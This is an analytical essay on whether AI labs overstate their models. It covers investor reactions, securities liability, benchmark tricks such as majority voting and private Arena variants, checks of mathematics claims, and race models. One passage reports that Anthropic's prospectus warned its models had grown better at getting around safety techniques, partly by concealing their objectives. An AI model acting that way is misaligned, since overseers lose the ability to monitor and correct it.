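At the last launch in the model, the firm has no reputation left to protect, and nobody believes what it says. A lab that thinks the next one or two generations of AI models will decide the race is likely to worry less about future customers' distrust.

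### How markets have responded

Investors sometimes punish a bad demonstration severely. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard with an example that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters reported the error two days later, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion. The mistake was probably not the only cause, because Microsoft had shown a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot the day before, and a Google event in Paris on the day of the fall disappointed many viewers. The shares recovered within about three months.

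Markets reacted more slowly to DeepSeek's R1, which was released on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had analysed the model and early adoption figures had circulated. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17% on 27 January. Fortune (2025) put the loss at $600 billion, the largest one-day fall in any company's value up to then.

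Outsiders had been able to test R1's abilities for a week before share prices moved. But investors were alarmed by how little it had cost, and most of the evidence for that came from DeepSeek. Its figure of $5.576 million for training the underlying model left out earlier research and experiments. Many investors wrongly concluded that labs would need fewer chips, a mistake they could have made even if the cost claim was true. Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

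In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several benchmarks. Taboga compares price changes around the two releases:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
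| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese lab) | not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga suggests that investors took R1 as news about chip demand and K3 as news of another competitor. K3 was not especially cheap, and labs that sold similar models and had few other businesses lost the most. Moonshot was not listed, so the table does not show what it gained. Within days it was reportedly seeking a share sale in Hong Kong that would value it at about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual recurring revenue. It also had to stop taking new subscribers for a time because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

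Price moves over a day or two can't show what a model launch caused. The days measured in July included company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. K3's apparent effect also depends on the comparison, because Nvidia lost 4.6% in those days but did better than the chip index, which lost 5.8%.

Averaging over many launches helps with this problem. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) ranked companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in the use of AI models. Around releases by frontier labs, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for factors known to drive share returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had smaller effects.

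A launch can also help some companies while hurting others. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to less exposed firms around the DeepSeek release, probably because they expected cheaper models.

The evidence from bonds is less consistent. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The falls seemed to begin before release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open-weight models and found that yields rose around their releases. When open and closed models were combined, the effect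 was close to zero. Björkegren's results for the shares of American technology companies were too noisy to support a conclusion.

All of these studies cover releases, when the product and the claims about it arrive together, so they can't show how much a lab would gain from the claims alone, let alone from exaggerating them. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no listed shares in the periods studied. An older study of company shares gives some reason to doubt investors' first impressions. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes research on 208 cars announced in advance, in which investors' initial reactions correctly predicted the car's later performance only 48% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

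### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made false claims riskier for the company. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the final registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an important false statement or left out something it had to disclose. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The company can't defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, although its directors and the banks that sold the shares can use that defense.

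Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share. If a correction about Anthropic's models brought the price down to $63, they could claim up to $20 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

Claims made after the listing fall under a different rule, 10b-5, which requires investors to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule also covers sales of private shares, but a listing creates far more potential plaintiffs. In a large public market, courts generally presume that a public misstatement affected the price, so buyers can sue together even if they never read the statement. A launch post written for programmers can therefore become evidence in a shareholder lawsuit. Shareholders could easily argue that a false claim about Claude was important, since nearly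 all of Anthropic's revenue depends on Claude.

US securities law discourages precise falsehoods much more than hype. Under a 1995 law, a listed company is generally not liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false. This protection does not cover statements of present fact, so a listed lab takes a greater legal risk by misreporting a test score than by predicting that its next model will transform medicine. Initial public offerings are also excluded, so Anthropic could not rely on the protection for its prospectus, although courts may still take careful warnings into account. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague praise such as "most useful model", because no reasonable investor would rely on it.

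A warning can also mislead. In 2021 a US appeals court let a suit against Alphabet proceed because the company had described security problems as possible when, investors said, it already knew of one. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress could create a similar legal problem if the company had already concluded that it met the threshold. The wording was accurate if Anthropic was still unsure.

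Silence is legally safer than a strong announcement. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A listed lab can usually keep quiet about a strong unreleased model, as long as it isn't trading its own shares, no specific disclosure rule applies, and its silence doesn't make its other statements misleading.

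A listing also makes good news more valuable. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a 1% rise in its share price from that level would add almost $10 billion to its value. A higher price helps the company raise money and pay recruits in shares. If the price falls, outside shareholders can sell or sue but have little power to replace the people in charge. According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, the founders' company would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board.

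### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's IPO filing of 26 October became known for its warnings, which fill 93 of its 335 pages, or about 28%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls them perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions. Anthropic could have left out much of this detail if it had only wanted to look normal.

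Mowshowitz reads the same document as playing down the danger. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like an ordinary company as possible, so it mentions existential risk briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as routine. The wording of the key sentence supports this reading. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" (reproduced in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). An investor who read only that sentence would not guess how large Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the danger is. Nolan notes that he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

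The page count is weak evidence against this reading. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Warnings help protect a company from lawsuits, so its lawyers have reason to include every danger they can think of, whether or not the managers worry about it. Much of the section also covers more ordinary problems, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Acknowledging that a catastrophe is possible does Anthropic little harm, but telling investors that its chief executive thinks one is quite likely might do a lot. Mowshowitz's reading therefore fits better on the likelihood of disaster.

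A company can play down its models' dangers without playing down their abilities, and the filing sounds confident about what AI can do. Anthropic predicted that AI would change the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did. Some of the filing's warnings also contain claims of strength. ABC News quotes a warning that Anthropic's most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. An investor could take that as a reason to worry about the company or as a sign of how good its models are.

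## How labs' past claims compared with later tests

If labs mainly inflate claims that are slow to check, their benchmark scores for released models should be fairly accurate, because outsiders can repeat those tests. The best evidence supports this. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, with its own repeated runs. In a later post, it reported that developers' scores match independent results. For example, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 83.7% for its MiMo-V2-Flash model, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%.

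Some claimed scores are still much higher than later tests found. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch thought different test settings explained the gap but couldn't say which ones, because testers often don't publish the exact prompt they used.

Coding scores vary more because they depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what it sees. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 solved 76.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Epoch measured 68% with its own scaffold. Both figures can be right, but a customer who doesn't use OpenAI's scaffold may get a result closer to Epoch's.

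LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compares developers' coding claims with independent evidence for 49 models and finds a correlation of 0.79. Models with higher claimed scores therefore tend to be better, but the correlation doesn't measure whether labs exaggerate, because it would be just as high if every lab added ten points to its score. LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, from the Chinese company Meituan, has the largest gap in the developer's favour.

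A lab whose figure is somewhat higher than an outsider's has not necessarily exaggerated, because independent scores have problems too. Artificial Analysis raised its overall score for Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 after it began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looked for faulty tasks, such as one that lacked instructions for preparing the images it used. Correcting for such faults raised one coding agent's score from 76.8% to 87.5%, but the agent fell eight places because others gained more. METR's time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

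### How a true score can mislead

A lab can give its own model more attempts than its rival's. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. For each question, Google had sampled 32 lines of reasoning from Gemini. GPT-4's score came from a simpler method with a single answer. Google's technical report gave the results for both methods:

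| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 samples per question | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| One answer, after five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Gemini led on one method and trailed on the other, but the headline compared its better score with GPT-4's worse one.

xAI made a similar comparison in February 2025. Its chart showed Grok 3 beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition. Grok's score used the most common answer from 64 attempts, and the chart omitted OpenAI's score by the same method. When each model had one attempt, o3-mini-high was ahead. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts in the past.

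Voting, which means taking a model's most common answer from many attempts, can make a large difference. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. It will probably fail with one attempt, but the right answer will almost always be the most common among 64 attempts.

A lab's announced score can also come from a model that used more computing power than the version customers get. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI said that its unreleased o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it used a lot of computing power. Epoch AI tested the released version four months later and measured about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* covers the discrepancy. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower score close to Epoch's, and the company said it had since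 optimised o3 for speed and everyday use. Epoch had also used a newer set of problems, so the two scores were not strictly comparable.

Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI in this case. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and Epoch disclosed this only after the o3 announcement.

A lab can avoid most disputes over its scores by having an outside group test the model before launch. When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it reported 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark and keeps some of the puzzles private, had verified the score.

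A lab can mislead readers by choosing which benchmarks to publish, even when every test is fair. Suppose two models are equally good and each has an even chance of winning on any of 20 benchmarks. Each model then has an 87% chance of winning at least eight. Its lab could publish only those results, and the model would look better on every benchmark reported.

How a model compares also depends on which rivals the lab chooses. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training, had outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and models from Anthropic and Google on some science and mathematics tests. The Google model was Gemini 2.0 Pro, but Google had released the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro eleven days earlier.

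Models may also have seen the test questions in training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that compared models' scores on public questions with their scores on newly written ones. Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new questions, and the gap tended to be larger for models more likely to reproduce the public questions word for word. Many frontier models showed little or no gap. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also found large differences between models, so subtracting a standard amount from every score would lower some scores too much.

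In a demonstration, viewers see only the examples the lab selects. Google's staff made a December 2023 video of Gemini by giving the model still images and typed prompts, but in the video Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw in real time. The prompt for a game of rock, paper, scissors included the hint that it was a game. Google described the prompts in a blog post published with the video, and journalists pointed out the difference within about a day.

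### Llama 4 on the Chatbot Arena

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, Meta said that Maverick performed well for its cost and that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena, and now called Arena). This website shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks them to vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The experimental version ranked second.

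The version of Maverick that people could download was different from the experimental version ranked on the Arena. In more than 2,000 contests that the Arena published, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. When the site adjusted for style, that version dropped from second to fifth. The Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, a week after the announcement. The Decoder notes that score differences between models are often small, so a fall of 30 places may sound worse than it is.

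The Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". According to the AI Incident Database report that quotes this reply, Meta had not explicitly broken the Arena's rules. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. He attributed users' reports of uneven quality to problems with how various services were running the models.

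Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was openly critical of Meta's AI leadership by then, but his account matches what Meta had already acknowledged about the Arena score.

Meta's sentence about the 1417 score was misleading because it supported a claim about Maverick with the score of a model Meta was not releasing. The sentence was literally true, and the word "experimental" was a clue for careful readers. But if Meta had also tested the downloadable version and knew that it scored much lower, the claim was an overstatement.

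The Arena let labs test model variants privately and publish only the score of the one they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the Arena shortly before the Llama 4 launch, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard.

Publishing the best of many scores can inflate the result even if all the variants are equally good. Arena scores are estimates, and the models that Singh and colleagues entered had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If a lab tested 27 identical copies with that margin, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues ran a small version of this test by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and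 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena correctly replied that the two identical copies' scores were not meaningfully different, because their margins of error overlapped. With margins of this size, luck alone would separate two copies by about 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a lab that can hide the lower score still benefits from that luck.

The two sides disagree much more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulation found that testing 20 variants gains about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from only 10. The Arena estimates about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The spread explains most of the disagreement. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 variants is about 1.9 standard deviations above average, so a gain of 50 points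 needs a standard deviation of about 27 points, while the Arena's estimate implies about 5.

Some of the spread is luck, and its effect fades as more votes come in. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 20 points too high, another 27,000 fair votes will reduce the error to about 2 points. The rest reflects real differences between variants, and the Arena considers it good that labs can find their best model this way. But labs quote the early score in their launch announcements. After the dispute, the Arena promised that if a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until voters had cast 2,000 fresh votes.

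Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the labs they criticised, and the Arena was defending its own leaderboard. The Arena denied favouring large labs, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that the Arena had helped Cohere test nine.

Labs can also improve their scores by training on what Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues trained models on data that included different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a related benchmark. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many Arena points a lab would gain, but it does show that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without improving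 much in general.

Maverick seems to have fallen to 32nd place mainly because Meta entered one model and released a different one. Luck in private testing is probably too small an effect to explain the drop.

### Claims about mathematics

A lab does not need to release a model to prove that the model solved a mathematics problem, because experts can check the solution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that unreleased models had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google on 21 July, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

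Only Google had entered officially, so the Olympiad's own coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers. The difference mattered because 35 was the lowest score that earned a gold medal. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on self-reported results from labs that had not disclosed their methods in advance. However, OpenAI published its proofs, and no serious error in them came to light.

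The two labs also disagreed about when they could announce. Willison quotes both accounts. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that the Olympiad's board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that formal participants had to wait longer, a week by some accounts and ten days by others. OpenAI was not a formal participant, so both labs may have described their instructions accurately. By skipping the official grading, OpenAI got two days of attention as the only lab with a gold-level score.

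Luong and Lockhart (2025) state in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the Olympiad confirmed the answers but did not validate the model or how Google had used it. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions, while OpenAI said that it had not optimised its model for the Olympiad. Google's and OpenAI's identical scores could therefore reflect different levels of general ability. Google also disclosed that the faster version it sold to subscribers from August reached only bronze level in Google's own tests.

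OpenAI staff were less careful in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). His site lists a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and other staff who had repeated the claim apologised.

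Weil may simply have misunderstood the label, but The Decoder argues that at least one colleague, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". If so, the episode was partly an overstatement and not only a mistake. The mistake is easy to make. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two young enthusiasts who announced on Christmas morning that GPT-5.2 had solved another Erdős problem. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

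A later mathematical claim by OpenAI held up. On 20 May 2026 the company announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. This time OpenAI had asked nine outside mathematicians to check the proof first, and it published their comments with the result, according to The Decoder. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* lists Bloom among the commentators. Within days, other mathematicians used related techniques to solve further problems.

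Google DeepMind has published figures that make its successes easier to judge. In January 2026 one of its teams reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, and it counted the two groups separately. In May another team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If the team had reported only the nine successes, readers might have thought that the agent could solve most of the problems it tried.

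Anthropic had almost no room to overstate its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because others could check it by computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People could verify it without trusting Anthropic or reading every line, by confirming that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumed nothing it shouldn't, then running the computer check. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

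A computer check of the proof can't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This suggests that both contributed a lot, but the finished proof would look the same whether Alpöge had supplied most of the ideas or hardly any. Outsiders would need the full record of the work, including the failed attempts, to settle the question.

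### Launches that come close together

Rival labs often launch within days of each other, which can leave outsiders little time to test one model before attention moves to the next. Singh and colleagues describe a week in November 2024 when a new Gemini model took first place on the Arena on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model regained the lead on the 21st. A lab can respond to a rival's launch almost immediately if it has a tested version in reserve, and they argue that Google could hardly have retaken the lead so quickly without testing several versions at once.

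Another cluster came in April 2026. AI Stats lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April, Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April.

Launch dates alone are weak evidence that labs time their announcements to hurt each other. If four labs each launched six models a year on random days, about 14% of launches would fall within a day of a rival's, and about half would fall within a week. There seems to be no public study comparing real launch dates with such a baseline. Internal plans showing that a lab moved a launch after learning of a rival's would be better evidence.

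### How long the checks took

The delay before a check depended mostly on what the lab made available:

| Claim | Date | Who could check it | What they found | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google: Gemini chats about live video | December 2023 | Anyone who read Google's blog post | Still images and typed prompts | About a day |
| OpenAI: o3 scores over 25% on FrontierMath | December 2024 | Epoch AI, after release | About 10% for the released version | Four months |
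| xAI: Grok 3 beats o3-mini-high | February 2025 | Anyone with OpenAI's published scores | Ahead only with extra attempts | Days |
| Meta: Llama 4 scores 1417 | April 2025 | Arena and its users | Downloadable version ranked 32nd | One week |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 solves ten open problems | October 2025 | Mathematicians who knew the literature | Solutions already published | Days at most |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% | February 2026 | ARC Prize | Confirmed | None |
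| OpenAI: unit distance conjecture is false | May 2026 | Nine mathematicians | Confirmed | None |
| Anthropic: Riemann hypothesis is true | November 2026 | Anyone able to run Lean | Confirmed | One day |

All three confirmed claims were published with a check or a way to run one. This fits the theory of verifiable disclosure, in which labs with strong results prove them. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and o3's high score was probably genuine for the version and computing budget that OpenAI used.

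Outsiders who can't repeat a lab's work can sometimes still check whether its claims are consistent. In early 2025 many people doubted that DeepSeek could have trained the model underlying R1 for $5.576 million. DeepSeek had reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time, priced at $2 an hour, to train a model that used 37 billion parameters for each word fragment on 14.8 trillion fragments. By a standard rule, training takes about six operations per parameter per fragment, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total. Each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second, which is quite achievable, since it is roughly a sixth of the chip's theoretical maximum at the low precision that DeepSeek mostly used. The amount of training data was still DeepSeek's own figure, but the sceptics were wrong to think the cost of the final training run impossibly low.

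These cases don't show how often labs overstate their models, because famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose labs make 1,000 claims and inflate 50 of them. If journalists write about 40 of the inflated claims and only 10 of the accurate ones, 80% of the well-known claims will be exaggerations, compared with 5% of all claims.

The systematic comparisons avoid some of this bias, but they cover only benchmark scores for released models, so their results can't be extended to training costs, private tests or unreleased models. For example, Meta never released Behemoth, so outsiders couldn't test whether it beat GPT-4.5.

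## When news of progress makes rivals speed up

The software firms that Bayus and colleagues studied may have announced products early to discourage competitors. But such news can also make a competitor work harder. The effect depends mostly on whether the competitor thinks it can still catch up.

Suppose a rival could start its next training run earlier by spending an extra $300 million. If it believes the leader is only a few months ahead, it expects an earlier model to win back $500 million of sales, so it spends the money (pursuit). If it believes the leader will stay ahead regardless, it expects to win back only $100 million, so it doesn't (deterrence). The leader would therefore like to hide progress that the rival could match and publicise progress that it couldn't.

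A lab that hides its progress gives up whatever a strong announcement would have won from customers, investors and recruits. Suppose the lab in the earlier example, which earns an extra $1 billion for each month it has the best model, could bring in $400 million by announcing early. If rivals sped up in response, its lead would end a month sooner. Announcing early would then raise the lab's expected earnings only if the chance of that response were below 40%.

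*Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) analyses a harder version of this problem, in which firms want outsiders to know how good their research is but can show it only in ways that directly help competitors. A lab raising money has this problem if its most convincing evidence is a new training method, since rivals could use the method. A test score checked by an outside group reveals much less, but rivals still learn that the result is possible, which is part of what DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's o1.

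### Rivals that are level and rivals that are behind

News can change how hard a rival works even if it reveals no technical secrets. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. More effort brings the next breakthrough sooner on average, at a rising cost. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without explaining how, much as Samsung did when it published a video of its folding phone.

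For a patent worth 1, a cost parameter of 1 and a discount rate of 10%, Kocourek's equations give the following levels of effort when each firm can see the other's progress:

| | Other firm has no breakthrough | Other firm has one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort of a firm with no breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Effort of a firm with one breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a rival makes a breakthrough, a firm that has none cuts its effort by almost 30%, because its chance of winning has dropped. If the firm already has a breakthrough of its own, it raises its effort by nearly half, because the two firms are now level and a little more speed could decide the race.

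When progress is secret, a firm that proves its breakthrough doesn't know how its rival will react. The proof discourages a rival that is behind but leads one that is level, or soon will be, to speed up. The firm also gets no information in return, because in the model a firm never reveals its own success once it knows that the other has succeeded.

Kocourek's numerical results therefore depend on how hard the research is. If breakthroughs take a long time, a rival that is behind will probably stay behind for a while, so firms reveal their success at once. If breakthroughs come easily, firms never reveal. In between, each firm would prefer the other to reveal first, and they reveal only some of the time. Kocourek measures difficulty by the profit that a firm with no competitors could expect at the start. Firms reveal at once if that profit is below about 26% of the patent's value and never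 reveal if it is above about 35%. With the numbers behind the table, research is just easy enough that neither firm ever reveals.

Frontier AI resembles the easy case in that followers have usually matched a leader's released models within months, which would favour secrecy. But Kocourek's race has one winner and the rival is the only audience, while AI labs sell one model after another and need customers and investors to know about them.

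### Whether rivals should know where they stand

Pursuit can also make a race more dangerous if labs save time by skipping safety work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how this danger changes with what teams know about each other. Each team has an ability score and can give up between 0 and 1 points of it for safety. The team with the highest remaining score builds the first powerful AI, and the points it gave up equal the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. If the winner gave up 0.3 points, its AI has a 70% chance of causing one.

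Suppose two teams' abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 4, and each team thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the formulas give no risk of disaster, because cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by only 2.5 percentage points but add 10 points to the risk of disaster if it won anyway. The risk is about 8% if each team knows only its own ability, and about 23% if both teams know both abilities.

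A team that knows only its own ability cuts safety if it scores below 2. The winner will have cut safety only if both teams score below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. When all the scores are public, the leader's safety level is limited to its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3. The leader therefore takes risks whenever the teams are within a point of each other, even if both are very capable. The teams are that close 44% of the time.

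Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but teams that mind losing less can be safer when scores are public than when they are private. If each team thinks the other's success would be half as bad as a disaster, and abilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% when both teams know both scores and 78% when each knows only its own.

In that model the better team always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome too. It studies two states developing a dangerous military technology, and uses a parameter for how strongly a lead affects the odds of winning. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62% of the time when this parameter is 1, and 99% of the time when it is 10.

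The conclusion changes when luck affects who wins the race. Public information can reveal that the states are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes how the gap between competitors matters, since a state that is behind and not very capable avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up.

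Which result fits AI labs depends on how much a small lead matters. In Gan's model of the takeoff period, a four-month lead only modestly increases a lab's share of the contested prize. If the real race is like that, labs might be safer knowing how far ahead or behind they are. But Gan assumed the size of that effect. If a lab thinks a few months' lead in self-improving AI would decide the whole race, it has reason to expect the more dangerous outcome.

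Secrecy doesn't reliably stop rivals from speeding up either, because a rival that can't see the leader's progress may overestimate it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the first atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

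Secrecy also makes it harder for labs to stop racing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm in its model would stop advancing if and only if its rivals did. If firms can't reliably tell whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition. This is awkward for a lab that wants the industry to slow down, as Mowshowitz says Anthropic does. To agree on a slowdown, labs would have to show each other at least some of what they would rather hide.

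### A lab that finds a danger

A lab may have a good reason to disclose a hazard even when a rival is listening. If its tests show that a model can break into widely used software, the people who maintain that software need to know. But the warning is also evidence that the lab has a strong model. Ding models the choice of whether to warn, assuming that the lab can prove the hazard and that the warning doesn't directly disclose the lab's progress.

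A rival hears the warning, or hears nothing, and then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up. Five quantities determine what happens:

- *b* is what the lab gains by warning, both from the protection it brings and from any outside reward.
- *K_H* is what pursuit costs the lab if it is advanced, meaning that it has a valuable lead that the rival could still catch. Ding sets this at 3.
- *K_L* is what pursuit costs a lab that is not advanced, set at 1.
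- *q* is the chance that a lab with evidence of a hazard is advanced, set at 0.7.
- *u* is how sure the rival must be that the lab is advanced before speeding up pays, set at 0.6.

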